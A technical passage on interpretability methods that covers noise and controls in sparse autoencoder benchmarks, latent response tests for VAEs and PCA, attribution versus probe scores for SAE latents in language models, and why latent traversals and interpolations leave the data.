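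### Noise and errors in the benchmarks

Comparisons with a control also require a stable score that measures the right thing. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran six of the SAEBench evaluations five times each on the same SAE, changing only the evaluation's random seed. Chanin calculated that a difference between two single runs is unlikely to be noise at the 95% level if it is at least about $3.93\,s$, where $s$ is the standard deviation across the five runs.

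| Evaluation | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 datasets, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Probing, 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Autointerpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, changing the target only | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

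The trained SAE and the frozen decoder differ by 0.03 in single-latent probing, which would be within the noise if each score came from one run on five datasets. The same kind of test is far more precise with the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues assembled.

These thresholds cover only the noise from repeating an evaluation, and retraining the SAE adds more noise. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs with three seeds each. Differences between the four variants were clearly distinguishable from differences between seeds on only 7 of 34 measures, and 4 of those 7 measured reconstruction.

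Two of the evaluations failed more basic checks. Spurious correlation removal, a score based on Marks's example of professions and gender, measures how much of a classifier's bias disappears when the latents most associated with the unwanted cue are deleted. Targeted probe perturbation deletes the latents that matter most to one class and measures how much more that class's probe degrades than the others. With 500 latents deleted, both scores fell as training went on, so a barely trained SAE scored higher than a fully trained one.

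Chanin also built an oracle from planted features, with the true directions as its decoder columns and exactly the right latent values. On spurious correlation removal with 10 latents, the oracle ranked below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents, SAEs that recovered the features better tended to score worse, with a rank correlation of −0.64. An oracle complements a random control because a sound score should be low for random features and high for correct ones.

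Sparse probing did better, and its scores generally rose with feature recovery. But when the concept was a single planted feature and the probe could use 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE exceeded 99% accuracy, even though their average cosine similarity with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin could not run autointerpretation or RAVEL on planted features, because they have no meaning in words. For those two evaluations, the frozen and untrained controls remain the main checks.

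### Choosing a control

Each control addresses a particular doubt, and most have a counterpart for PCA.

| Doubt | Control for an SAE latent | Control for a principal component |
|---|---|---|
| Would any direction do? | Frozen decoder | Random rotation of the leading components |
| Would any pattern of activity get a good description? | Frozen encoder | Random projection that is strongly active equally often |
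| Did the network have to learn this? | SAE trained on a randomised network | PCA on a randomised network |
| Did searching through many candidates produce the match? | Same search with shuffled labels | Same search with shuffled labels |
| Would another run find it? | SAEs from new seeds | PCA on separate halves of the texts |
| Can the method find what is there? | Planted features of unequal frequency | Planted directions of unequal variance |
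| Does the score reward correct features? | Oracle dictionary | Planted directions themselves |
| Does the network use it? | Change it and observe the output | Change it and observe the output |

The random directions for a frozen decoder should have the same covariance as the activations. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, matching the covariance raised the frozen decoder's explained variance from 0.43 to 0.57, so a comparison with uniformly random directions would have overstated the benefit of learning.

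Rotating the leading principal components within the subspace they span changes the individual axes but not the subspace. If a language model describes the rotated axes as well as the original ones, the original descriptions are not evidence that the principal axes are special.

PCA also finds components in pure noise. With 5,000 inputs and 512 uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1, the first principal component has a sample variance of about 1.74, although the true variance is 1 in every direction. To measure how much variance noise alone produces, a researcher can shuffle each coordinate separately across inputs, which destroys the correlations, and run PCA again. Components whose variance does not exceed that of the shuffled ones need no interpretation.

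Splitting the texts in half tests whether a component is stable. For $N$ independent, normally distributed inputs, sampling error rotates two components with variances $\lambda_1 > \lambda_2$ into each other by a typical angle, in radians, of

$$\frac{\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2/N}}{\lambda_1-\lambda_2}$$

With 10,000 inputs and variances of 1.05 and 1.00, this angle is about 12°. Tokens from the same text are not independent, so the real angle would be larger. If the axes change between halves but the plane they span does not, the researcher should interpret the plane and avoid naming either axis.

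Shuffling labels, rotating components and splitting the data are sensible first checks because they need no new autoencoder. A frozen SAE takes about as much compute as a normal one, roughly 12 hours on a single GPU in the experiments of Korznikov and colleagues. The control must go through the same steps as the real method, including the choice of the best latent, with the same number of settings tried. Korznikov and colleagues also advise using several seeds and judging the gap between the control and the real method separately on each measure.

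Suppose a set of latents has an average autointerpretation score of 0.85, compared with 0.60 for a frozen encoder and 0.84 for an SAE on a randomised network. The gap between 0.85 and 0.60 is evidence that the SAE learned patterns that people can describe. The lead over the randomised network is too small to suggest that the language model learned those patterns. If the latents also respond to many different tokens, unlike those from the randomised network, that is some evidence that the language model did learn them. The next step would then be to change the latents and observe the model's output.

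## Testing a latent by changing it, decoding and encoding again

MIG, DCI and similar scores depend only on the encoder, so testing whether the decoder uses a latent requires changing the latent and examining the output. Suppose an encoder stores the size of a shape in two latents, $z_1$ and $z_2$, but the decoder uses $z_1$ to draw the shape and ignores $z_2$. Both latents predict size perfectly, so a linear probe could use either one, but changing $z_2$ doesn't change the picture. A VAE's prior penalty discourages latents like $z_2$, but a plain autoencoder has no such penalty.

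In a latent traversal, people usually judge the change by eye. Leeb and colleagues measured it with the model's own encoder.

### The latent response

Let $f$ be the encoder, which returns the mean code of an image, and $g$ the decoder. The latent response function decodes a code and encodes the result, $h(z) = f(g(z))$. The test has four steps:

1. Draw a code $z$ from the prior.
2. Replace latent $j$ with a new value from that latent's distribution and keep the others.
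3. Decode the original and the edited code, and encode both images.
4. Record how far each latent differs between the two results.

The method relies on a side effect of VAE training. The decoder receives noisy codes and has to turn every code in an input's cloud into the same image, so it learns to filter out the noise. If $s$ is the centre of the cloud for an image $x$ and $u$ is the noise, then to first order

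$$h(s+u) \approx s + J_f\,(g(s)-x) + J_f J_g\,u$$

where $J_f$ and $J_g$ are the Jacobians of the encoder and decoder. The middle term is the encoder's reaction to reconstruction errors, and the last is the noise that the decoder fails to remove. If both are small, the response recovers $s$, and a change in the response reflects a change in the image.

The latent response matrix summarises many such edits:

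$$M_{jk}^2 = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\big|h_k(z^{\,j\leftarrow\tilde z_j}) - h_k(z)\big|^2$$

Here $z^{\,j\leftarrow\tilde z_j}$ is the code with latent $j$ set to the new value $\tilde z_j$. The factor ½ scales the average squared difference between two independent standard normal values from 2 to 1.

A diagonal entry $M_{jj}$ measures whether the encoder can detect a change in latent $j$. It is close to 1 if re-encoding recovers the new value and 0 if the edit has no detectable effect, as with a latent that has stayed at the prior. An off-diagonal entry $M_{jk}$ measures how much latent $k$ changes when only latent $j$ is edited. In the example with two size latents, editing $z_1$ changes the drawn size and therefore both re-encoded latents, so $M_{11} = M_{12} = 1$. Editing $z_2$ does not change the drawn size, so $M_{21} = M_{22} = 0$.

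### Two latents that form one variable

Suppose a model stores an angle in two latents, so that the codes of real images lie on a circle of radius 1. Start from the code $(0.6, 0.8)$ and set the first latent to −1. The edited code $(-1, 0.8)$ is 1.28 from the centre, off the circle. If decoding and re-encoding move it to the nearest point of the circle, the result is

$$\frac{(-1,\;0.8)}{1.28} \approx (-0.78,\;0.62)$$

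The second latent has moved from 0.8 to 0.62, although nobody edited it. Editing it would move the first latent in the same way. Leeb and colleagues take such a two-way response as a sign that the two should be read as one variable.

The effect can be modest even in this ideal case. If codes come from a standard normal prior and the response maps each one to the nearest point on a circle of radius $\sqrt2$, where each coordinate has variance 1, the diagonal entries are 1 and the off-diagonal entries are about 0.29.

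The main experiment used a β-VAE with $\beta = 4$ and 24 latents, trained on 3Dshapes, a dataset of images of an object in a coloured room. Eleven latents had diagonal entries between 0.75 and 1.05, and the rest had collapsed to the prior. The table lists the pairs with the strongest responses; every other off-diagonal entry among the eleven is 0.10 or less.

| Latents A and B | What they encode | Response of B to A | Response of A to B |
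|---|---|---|---|
| 16 and 22 | Floor colour | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 15 and 23 | Wall colour | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 2 and 9 | Object colour | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 13 and 14 | Viewing angle | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 4 and 21 | Shape | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| 20 and 4 | Size and shape | 0.17 | 0.03 |

The first three rows fit the circle because hue is periodic. The viewing angle is not periodic in this dataset, but its two latents respond in much the same way. So a two-way response is a reason to read two latents together, but it does not establish that the factor is periodic. The matrix shows these pairs without labels, though naming them still requires labels or looking at the pictures.

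### Mapping the response

Leeb and colleagues plotted the displacement $u(z) = h(z) - z$ over a grid of codes to see the shape that a pair of latents forms. In the circle example, the displacement at distance $r$ from the centre points toward the circle and has length $|1-r|$. The divergence of $u$ is negative where the arrows converge and positive where they spread apart. Here it is $1/r - 2$, which equals −1 on the circle and is positive within ½ of the centre, where there are no data.

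The length of the displacement is a less reliable guide. A continuous network cannot switch abruptly between opposite sides of the circle, so the displacement may also shrink to zero at the centre, where the pulls balance. In a test with points on a double helix, the displacement was small both where the data lay and in the gaps between them, so the researchers used the divergence and a related measure of curvature.

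For the floor-colour latents, the map showed ten clusters, one for each floor colour in the dataset. The arrows converged almost everywhere, even far from the clusters, so the decoder tolerates much more noise than training required. Neither latent has a simple meaning alone, and together they represent something closer to ten discrete colours than a continuous range of hues.

### The causal disentanglement score

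The response matrix relates latents to one another. To relate them to known factors, Leeb and colleagues restricted the edits. For each factor $c$, such as size, they took groups of images that match in everything except $c$ and used only latent values from the codes of such a group:

$$M_{cj}^{*2} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\big|h_j(z^{\,j\leftarrow\tilde z_j}) - h_j(z)\big|^2, \qquad \tilde z_j \text{ from images that differ only in } c$$

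If latent $j$ is unrelated to size, its value is nearly constant within the group, so the replacement changes almost nothing and the entry is close to 0. This holds only if the original value of latent $j$ comes from the same group as its replacement. The published formula instead draws the original value from the whole prior, which would give a latent the same entry for every factor. The near-zero entries in the results suggest that the experiments used original values from the same group.

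The causal disentanglement score (CDS) is the share of all responses that belongs to each latent's strongest factor:

$$\text{CDS} = \frac{\sum_j \max_c M^*_{cj}}{\sum_{c,j} M^*_{cj}}$$

The researchers rescale the score so that its lowest possible value is 0. The table compares it with the encoder-only DCI disentanglement score. The MPI3D results come from the appendix of the paper by Leeb and colleagues. MPI3D's images of a robot arm are either simplified renderings ("toy") or photographs ("real").

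| Data and number of latents | Score | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=2$ | $\beta=4$ | $\beta=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3Dshapes, 12 | CDS | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| | DCI | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| 3Dshapes, 24 | CDS | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| | DCI | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| MPI3D toy, 12 | CDS | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| | DCI | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D real, 12 | CDS | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
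| | DCI | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

On 3Dshapes the two scores rank the values of $\beta$ in the same order, but DCI is somewhat lower. Leeb and colleagues suggest that DCI is too low because it counts latents that correlate with a factor but do not control it. For example, latent 4 in the model above gets 13% of the DCI credit for predicting size, but its conditioned response to size is only 0.02. Editing latent 20, the size latent, moves latent 4, with little effect in the other direction, so they conclude that latent 4 correlates with size only because latent 20 affects it.

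It is at least as plausible that the classifier predicts size from latent 20 and uses latent 4, which encodes shape, to correct for the effect of shape on latent 20. Latent 20 also has a response of 0.21 to shape, so its value depends slightly on the shape in the image. Latent 4 would then help predict size without correlating with it, like the second measurement in the two-dimensional classifier example.

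The example also does not explain the gap between the scores. The CDS formula gives about 0.96 when applied to the published entries for the eleven active latents, and about 0.97 when applied to their DCI importances. The models in the table score much lower. They presumably come from other training runs, and the gap between their scores may have another cause.

The disagreement on MPI3D is far larger, and the most likely cause is collapsed latents. CDS requires each latent to affect only one factor, but it does not require every factor to have a latent. A model with one active latent that affects only one of the seven factors would score 1 despite losing the other six. With $\beta = 4$ on the toy images, only two latents remained active, and the stronger penalty at $\beta = 8$ probably left no more than two. DCI is low in such a model because all seven factors are attributed to the few remaining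 latents. The perfect CDS therefore does not show that the code is good, and anyone who reports the score should also report how many latents are active and how many factors they cover.

### Why PCA passes

Leeb and colleagues tested only VAEs and β-VAEs, but for PCA the result follows from algebra. Let the columns of $C$ be the principal directions, which are perpendicular and have length 1. PCA decodes with $g(z) = Cz + \mu$ and encodes with $f(x) = C^\top(x-\mu)$, so

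$$h(z) = C^\top(Cz + \mu - \mu) = C^\top C\,z = z$$

Every decoded code lies in the subspace spanned by the components, so projecting it back onto them recovers the edited code exactly. When the components are rescaled to variance 1, the response matrix is the identity, so each latent is perfectly detectable and changing it affects no other latent.

This result does not depend on what the components mean. If we mix them with any invertible matrix $G$, encoding with $GC^\top$ and decoding with $CG^{-1}$, the response is again $z$. The arbitrary mixtures of size and brightness from the section on theory would pass the test as easily as size and brightness themselves, so an identity matrix shows only that the encoder reverses the decoder.

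PCA would also pass this test on the circle, where it should fail. Decoding the edited code $(-1, 0.8)$ and encoding it again with two components returns it unchanged, although no data lie there. The off-diagonal entries are zero and a map of the displacement would be blank, even though the two coordinates form one variable. The VAE reveals the connection because its decoder and encoder have learned where in the plane the data lie, whereas PCA finds only the plane itself.

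The conditioned matrix distinguishes good components from bad ones. Since PCA recovers every edit exactly after decoding and encoding again, $M^*_{cj}$ reduces to the standard deviation of component $j$ among images that differ only in factor $c$. If two components mix two factors equally, all four entries are equal and the CDS is 0, although the response matrix is still the identity. For PCA, the CDS therefore contains no information beyond what the encoder supplies. PCA's score would still be a useful baseline, because a β-VAE's score of 0.72 is hard to interpret without knowing how PCA scores on the same images.

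### When the encoder is a poor judge

The response function tests the autoencoder using the autoencoder's own encoder. If the encoder misses a visible change, a latent that does control the image gets a low diagonal entry. Conversely, the decoder could respond to a change in a latent by adding a faint pattern that the encoder detects but no person notices, and the latent would appear fully effective. Decoded images also differ from the images the encoder was trained on, especially when reconstructions are blurry. A classifier trained separately on real images would give a more independent measurement, but it would need labels.

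The conditioned matrix has the same problem. It measures whether latent $j$ has changed after decoding and encoding again, not whether the decoded image changed in factor $c$. Suppose a latent's value varies with both size and colour, but the decoder uses it only for colour. An edit between two images that differ in size would change the colour, the encoder would detect that change, and it would count towards the latent's score for size.

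The test also edits one latent at a time, so it gives too low a score to a code whose factors do not lie along the axes, as the MIG does. A user can rotate the code first, but the method does not find the rotation. The maps cover only two latents at once, and the computation they need rises steeply with more latents. All the experiments used small images from controlled datasets, and Leeb and colleagues note that the maps do not scale well to the large codes of high-quality image generators.

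### Encoders and decoders that disagree in SAEs

In an SAE, re-encoding can change the latent values after an edit simply because the directions overlap. Suppose the first of the three superposed features at 120° is already on. If we switch on the second latent too, then decode and re-encode, both values halve. The first latent changes even though we edited only the second, so an off-diagonal response in an SAE can reflect interference between separate features.

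A latent's decoder direction can also match a feature even though the encoder never activates the latent for that feature. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained SAEs with 128 latents on a small artificial network that represented 22 known features in eight dimensions. A common test counts a feature as recovered if a decoder direction has an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. In a degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 matched latents were never active when their feature was present, compared with two in a well-trained SAE.

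Some of these failures come from features that point in opposite directions. Suppose one feature has the direction $g$, another has $-g$, and the SAE has a latent with decoder direction $g$. The latent's direction has an absolute cosine of 1 with both features. When the second feature is present, however, the latent's score is negative and ReLU sets it to zero, so the latent can't detect that feature and removing the latent has no effect. Subtracting $g$ from the activations still adds the second feature, so the latent's direction can be used to steer towards it.

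Bal also used 83 concepts to examine an SAE for GPT-2. Only seven concepts had a matching direction, and one of the seven corresponding latents was inert. Seven latents are too few to estimate how common the problem is in real models.

### Activation scores and intervention effects

With language models, researchers usually feed an edited activation into the rest of the network and measure the output, as the RAVEL benchmark does. Running every possible edit takes a lot of compute, so they often choose latents by a score that takes less, such as the correlation between a latent's activity and the model's behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) tested whether such scores predict the effects of an edit.

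They compared the scores with what they call attribution, the effect that the network's gradient predicts. If $H$ is the activation, $\Delta(H)$ the edit and $F$ the log-probability of the correct answer, the attribution is

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\,[\Delta(H)\cdot\nabla F(H)]$$

One of their examples has the same structure as the two size latents. Both coordinates of an activation always have the same value $X$, and the network's output is the second coordinate. A linear probe on the first coordinate predicts the output perfectly, with a slope of 1. But the gradient is $(0,1)$, so changing the first coordinate alone doesn't change the output. Ordinary inputs can't reveal this, however many are tested, because they always give the two coordinates the same value.

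The experiments covered GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with one SAE, on eleven tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. The observational methods included correlations, probe coefficients and FDFI, an importance test that allows for dependence between latents. In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the main language of Turkey. Removing the latent that FDFI ranked first raised this to 0.353, while removing the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the second edit was only a quarter as large.

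Guo and colleagues chose this case after seeing the overall results, but those results show a similar pattern. For latents that FDFI had selected, the attribution was typically 3–5% of what a probe's coefficient implied. When they removed single latents, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for the probe.

The last figure misleadingly makes probes look worse than guessing. The probe reads only the final token, so it predicts no change for a latent that is inactive there, and the researchers counted every such prediction as wrong. Among the FDFI-selected latents whose probe coefficient and attribution were both clearly nonzero, the two had opposite signs in 27 of 141 cases. Probes greatly overestimate effects and miss those at other tokens, but they do not usually predict the wrong sign.

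Guo and colleagues also checked how often each method gave its top rank to the latent with the strongest steering response per unit of change. Random choice would pick that latent in about 3.3 of their 28 combinations of model and task.

| Ranking by | Step of one standard deviation | Step of one maximum activation | Step of five maximum activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 28 | 16 | 5 |
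| FDFI | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Probe coefficient | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The perfect result for small steps is nearly guaranteed, because a small step gives a numerical estimate of the same gradient, and both used the same prompts. The result at one maximum activation is better evidence that attribution helps. At five times the maximum activation, attribution does little better than chance, so strong steering requires testing the actual edit.

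A comparison on new prompts avoids this overlap. For each task, Guo and colleagues used each method to choose up to ten latents, then removed them together. The latents chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation or probe coefficients in all 28 combinations, by difference in means in 24, and by FDFI in 23, though the average advantage over FDFI was not statistically clear. Attribution is expected to have larger effects because it selects for the effect this test measures, and a large effect is not always useful. Averages can also hide differences between contexts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier work in which steering sometimes pushed the output in the opposite direction to the one intended.

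Guo and colleagues did not compare SAE directions with linear baselines such as a principal component or a difference in means, although the same gradient gives an attribution for either without extra computation. Their results help a researcher choose among the latents in an SAE's dictionary, but do not show whether the dictionary offers better directions for intervention than a linear method would.

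## Why latent traversals leave the data

A decoder returns an image for any code, including codes that no input produces. Training constrains its output only near the codes of real inputs, and elsewhere the image depends on how the network extrapolates. Because the network is continuous, the images usually change smoothly there too, so a smooth traversal may show the decoder's extrapolation instead of anything in the data.

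*From Points to Spheres* (2025) illustrates this with a small autoencoder for handwritten digits. A straight line between the codes of a 7 and an 8 decoded to a smooth sequence of images. Adding offsets of up to 15 to eight of the 128 latents changed the output little at first, then degraded the digit and could turn the whole image black.

Measuring each step's error relative to the two ends doesn't show whether a traversal stays within the data. *High-Fidelity Compression of Seismic Velocity Models via SIREN Auto-Decoders* (2026) interpolates between two maps of underground rock and treats symmetric errors as confirmation that the steps lie on a meaningful manifold. But fading one map into the other, pixel by pixel, gives the same pattern. If the two ends differ by a mean squared error $E$, a blend that is a fraction $\alpha$ of the way across has error $\alpha^2E$ relative to the first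 end. With the published $E$ of 0.00845, a blend would have errors of 0.00024 and 0.00092 at the first two steps, close to the paper's 0.00023 and 0.00089. The paper's midpoint error of 0.00156 is impossible, because anything equally far from both ends has an error of at least $E/4$, or 0.00211.

A stronger test compares the interpolated steps with real intermediate states. *Surrogate Modeling of 3D Rayleigh-Benard Convection with Equivariant Autoencoders* (2025) does this for a fluid simulation, which provides the true states between two snapshots. The interpolation error was negligible when only one state lay between them. This test can't be applied to photographs of two different people, because no true halfway image exists.

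### Codes on a curved surface

If all codes lie on a circle of radius 1 around the origin, the midpoint of the codes $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ lies inside the circle, where there are no codes. The midpoint is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which is about 0.71 from the origin.

Oring, Yakhini and Hel-Or (2020), in *Autoencoder Image Interpolation by Shaping the Latent Space*, found the same problem in images of a pole and its shadow. Only the height and compass direction of the light varied, so two latents were enough. An ordinary autoencoder arranged the codes in a crumpled region with dents in its boundary. Straight lines between codes crossed those dents, where the decoder produced unrealistic shadows. Oring and colleagues argue that a VAE's prior penalty makes this worse for continuous factors, because the penalty folds the surface of codes tightly into a small space.

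*Projected Coupled Diffusion for Test-Time Constrained Joint Generation* (2025) reports a similar pattern for faces. Linear interpolation between the VAE codes of two photographs was reliable only when the photographs had a similar structure and layout. When the pose differed, codes near the middle of the line decoded to implausible faces.

### Short midpoints in high dimensions

A code drawn from a standard normal prior with $M$ latents has a length close to $\sqrt M$, with a standard deviation of only about 0.71. The codes therefore lie near a thin shell. A point that is a fraction $\alpha$ of the way between two independent codes is shorter:

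$$\|z_\alpha\| \approx \sqrt{M\left(\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2\right)}$$

*Sampling Generative Networks* (White, 2016) gives the example of 100 latents. A sample typically has a length of 10, but the midpoint of two samples has a length of about 7.1, more than four standard deviations too short. The gap grows with $\sqrt M$, where $M$ is the number of latents. It is about 4.7 standard deviations for the 128-dimensional code in *Representation Learning via Composite Subspace Flow Matching* (2026), but only about 1.3 for a VAE with ten latents.

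Moving a single latent from −3 to 3 hardly changes the code's length, which stays between about 9.9 and 10.4 if the other 99 latents are fixed at typical values. Starting from the average code is riskier because that code has length 0. Moving one latent to 3 raises the length only to 3, so the whole traversal stays far inside the shell.

A code can have a high density under the prior even though the decoder was trained on almost no codes near it. The prior's density is highest at the centre, but samples rarely fall there because the central region has so little volume.

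Whether short codes decode badly depends on the model. White shows weak images from the middle of straight lines through an image generator's code space. *Latent Diffusion Model without Variational Autoencoder* (2025) tests diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image in many small steps. Linearly blending two noise vectors degraded the output of VAE-based models, but a model built on different image features still produced natural pictures. Images from codes of unusual length are therefore worth checking, but they may still be good.

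### Holes in the prior

A VAE's encoder can leave gaps even where the prior density is high. Suppose it gives half of the inputs codes near −1 on one latent and the other half codes near 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each group. The codes have mean 0 and variance 1.01, almost the same as the prior's, but a code of 0 is ten standard deviations from either group's mean. The prior penalty discourages such gaps, but training can still produce them if they improve reconstruction enough.

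Lin and Clark (2020), in *LaDDer*, measured the consequences on CelebA's celebrity portraits. They used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when two sets of images have more similar features. With a normal prior, reconstructions of real faces scored 100.3, but images decoded from random draws of the prior scored 250.3. The decoder could produce faces from the encoder's codes, but random draws from the prior were often unlike those codes. When Lin and Clark trained a flexible prior together with the VAE, the scores fell to 95.3 and 132.7.

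### Moving one latent at a time

In the typical traversal from the first section, one latent runs from −3 to 3 while the others keep their values. This range ignores any dependence between latents. Suppose two jointly normal latents each have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, and an image has the code $(1,1)$. Among codes whose second latent is 1, the first averages 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.44. Moving the first latent to −2 keeps it within two standard deviations of its overall mean, but puts it 6.7 standard deviations below the average for codes whose second latent is 1. Strongly regularised VAEs can also have this problem. Locatello and colleagues found that raising $\beta$ made the encoder's means more correlated.

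A traversal that follows the dependence between factors avoids the empty region but changes more than one factor at once. White computed a smile direction for CelebA as a difference in means. Men make up 48% of the unsmiling portraits and 35% of the smiling ones, and removing a smile along this direction also made faces look more male. White fixed this by repeating images until smiles were equally common among men and women.

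### Principal components leave the data too

People often display a principal component by adding it to an image in multiples of its standard deviation. This keeps the component's value within its normal range, but that value may not fit with the values of the image's other components.

Consider a strip of four pixels in which exactly one is white (1) and the rest are black (0), with all positions equally common. Every direction whose entries sum to zero has the same variance, so PCA may return $(1,1,-1,-1)/2$, which separates left from right. Its value is ½ for two of the images and −½ for the other two. Moving the image $(1,0,0,0)$ from ½ to −½ gives

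$$(1,0,0,0) - \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1) = (0.5,\,-0.5,\,0.5,\,0.5)$$

Half of the real images have a value of −½ on this component, but none has a pixel that is grey or darker than black.

Interpolation between PCA codes has the same problem. Because the decoder is linear, the midpoint decodes to the average of the two reconstructions, which looks like a double exposure. This failure is easy to see, but a nonlinear decoder may hide it by turning an unsuitable code into a convincing image.

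Applying PCA to an autoencoder's codes helps with linear dependence. For the two correlated latents, the components have variances of 1.9 and 0.1, so a step of two standard deviations along the second has a length of only 0.63. But PCA cannot detect the circle, because its two coordinates are already uncorrelated. Moving one component alone is safe if the codes are jointly normal, since the components are then independent.

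### Spherical interpolation

White's remedy for short midpoints is spherical linear interpolation, or slerp, which follows an arc instead of a straight line:

$$\text{slerp}(z_1,z_2;\alpha) = \frac{\sin((1-\alpha)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,z_1 + \frac{\sin(\alpha\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,z_2$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the two codes. Halfway between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the formula gives $(0.71, 0.71)$, which has length 1. Two independent codes with 100 latents are nearly perpendicular, so their spherical midpoint is close to $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ and has the right length, about 10. White found that slerp gave sharper images than straight lines.

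Slerp relies on the codes filling a sphere centred on the origin, so it can still cross a region that contains no codes. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) tested a diffusion model on points arranged in a C. Straight lines crossed the sparse interior, and slerp also drifted slightly off the C. *Representation Learning via Composite Subspace Flow Matching* applies slerp to several models, and one still jumps abruptly between kinds of image.

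### Training on interpolated codes

Another approach changes the autoencoder so that straight lines work. Berthelot, Raffel and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Interpolation in Autoencoders via an Adversarial Regularizer*, add a critic, a second network that looks at a decoded blend of two codes and estimates the mixing fraction $\alpha$. The autoencoder's loss gains a term that is small when the critic's estimate $d$ is 0, the value for an unblended image:

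$$\|x-\hat x\|^2 + \lambda\, d(\hat x_\alpha)^2$$

They tested this on images for which the correct interpolation is known. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels and shows a line of 16 pixels that starts at the centre, so its angle is the only factor. A perfect interpolation rotates the line steadily along the shorter way round. Berthelot and colleagues generated evenly spaced reference lines, matched each decoded step to the nearest one and computed two scores:

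- Mean Distance is the average cosine distance between the decoded images and their matches. It is high when the steps do not look like real lines.
- Smoothness is the largest change in angle between neighbouring steps, as a share of the total change, minus the share that an even rotation would have. With 11 images, an even rotation scores 0 and a sudden flip scores 0.9.

Every autoencoder had 64 latents. The plain one had the worst Mean Distance. A denoising autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct images from noisy copies, often faded one line into the other, as PCA would. An autoencoder with dropout, which randomly switches latents off during training, tended to repeat the first image and then flip to the second, with a Smoothness of 0.74. The VAE's intermediate images looked like real lines, but their angles did not follow a smooth or short path. Checking only how realistic each image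 looked would not have revealed this. The autoencoder with the critic had the best scores on both measures, though it sometimes rotated the line the longer way round.

Oring and colleagues object that a critic alone permits sharp transitions, since an autoencoder can satisfy it by jumping from one realistic image to another. They add one penalty for uneven change and another for steps whose codes change when decoded and re-encoded. They also say that the critic of Berthelot and colleagues does not seem to work for continuous factors. The lines test is a counterexample because its angle is continuous, but it has only one factor, while the pole images have two.

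An autoencoder that interpolates well does not necessarily learn codes that are useful for other purposes. Berthelot and colleagues trained linear classifiers on codes for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. With 256 latents, classifiers trained on their method's codes were 85% accurate, compared with 23% for those trained on the plain autoencoder's codes or on raw pixels. An adversarial autoencoder, which uses a critic to match its codes to the prior, also reached only 23%, even though its interpolations on real images were usually realistic. The denoising autoencoder reached 78%, although its interpolations were typically blurrier.

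In *Convergent autoencoder approximation of low bending and low distortion manifold embeddings*, Braunsmann, Rajković and colleagues (2024) train the encoder to preserve distances between nearby inputs and to map the average of two such inputs to the midpoint of their codes. Linear interpolation then works well between inputs that are not too far apart. The method requires the true distance and average for nearby inputs, which are available for a simulated sundial but not for most photographs.

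Because these methods reward realistic blends during training, a smooth interpolation is weak evidence that the data contain a continuous path between the two images.

### Paths through dense regions

If the autoencoder is already trained, a curved path can replace the straight one. Lin and Clark choose a sequence of codes that minimises the path's length, plus a penalty for uneven steps, minus the log-density of the codes. On handwritten digits and faces, these paths gave more realistic intermediate images than straight lines when the density came from Lin and Clark's learned prior. With a normal prior, neither kind of path worked well, because a code can be likely under that prior without decoding to a realistic image.

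Krishnagopal and Bedrossian (2020), in *Encoded Prior Sliced Wasserstein AutoEncoder for Learning Latent Representations of Data*, avoid estimating a density. Their method builds a network of sample codes:

1. For each code, compute the average distance to its nearest neighbours.
2. Connect codes whose separation is below a threshold multiple of that distance.
3. Raise the threshold until a route exists between every pair of codes.
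4. Find the route with the lowest total cost, where a hop of length $d$ costs $d^2$.

One hop of length 2 adds 4 to a route's total, while two hops of length 1 add 2, so the route with the lowest total tends to use short hops between close neighbours. On codes arranged in a spiral, the route followed the curve, while a straight line crossed largely empty space. The third step is a weakness when the data form separate groups, because raising the threshold until everything connects adds a hop across the gap. The method then returns a route even if the data contain none.

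Density-based paths are also drawn too strongly towards dense regions. *Be Tangential to Manifold* reports that one such path on the C-shaped data moved towards the densest part, even though its endpoints were less typical. On faces, such a path could replace unusual features with average ones halfway along.

### Shortest paths under the decoder's metric

The images decoded along a straight line in code space depend on how the autoencoder arranges its codes. *Only Bayes should learn a manifold* (Hauberg, 2018) describes a twist that rotates each code by an angle of $\sin(\pi\|z\|)$ radians. The twist leaves a standard normal distribution unchanged, and a decoder that first undoes it generates the same images. But it bends a straight line from the centre to a code of length 1 into a curve, rotating the line's midpoint by 57°. Hauberg concludes that straight-line interpolations are arbitrary.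 This goes a little too far for ordinary VAEs, because diagonal encoder noise suits some arrangements better than others, as explained in the section on theory.

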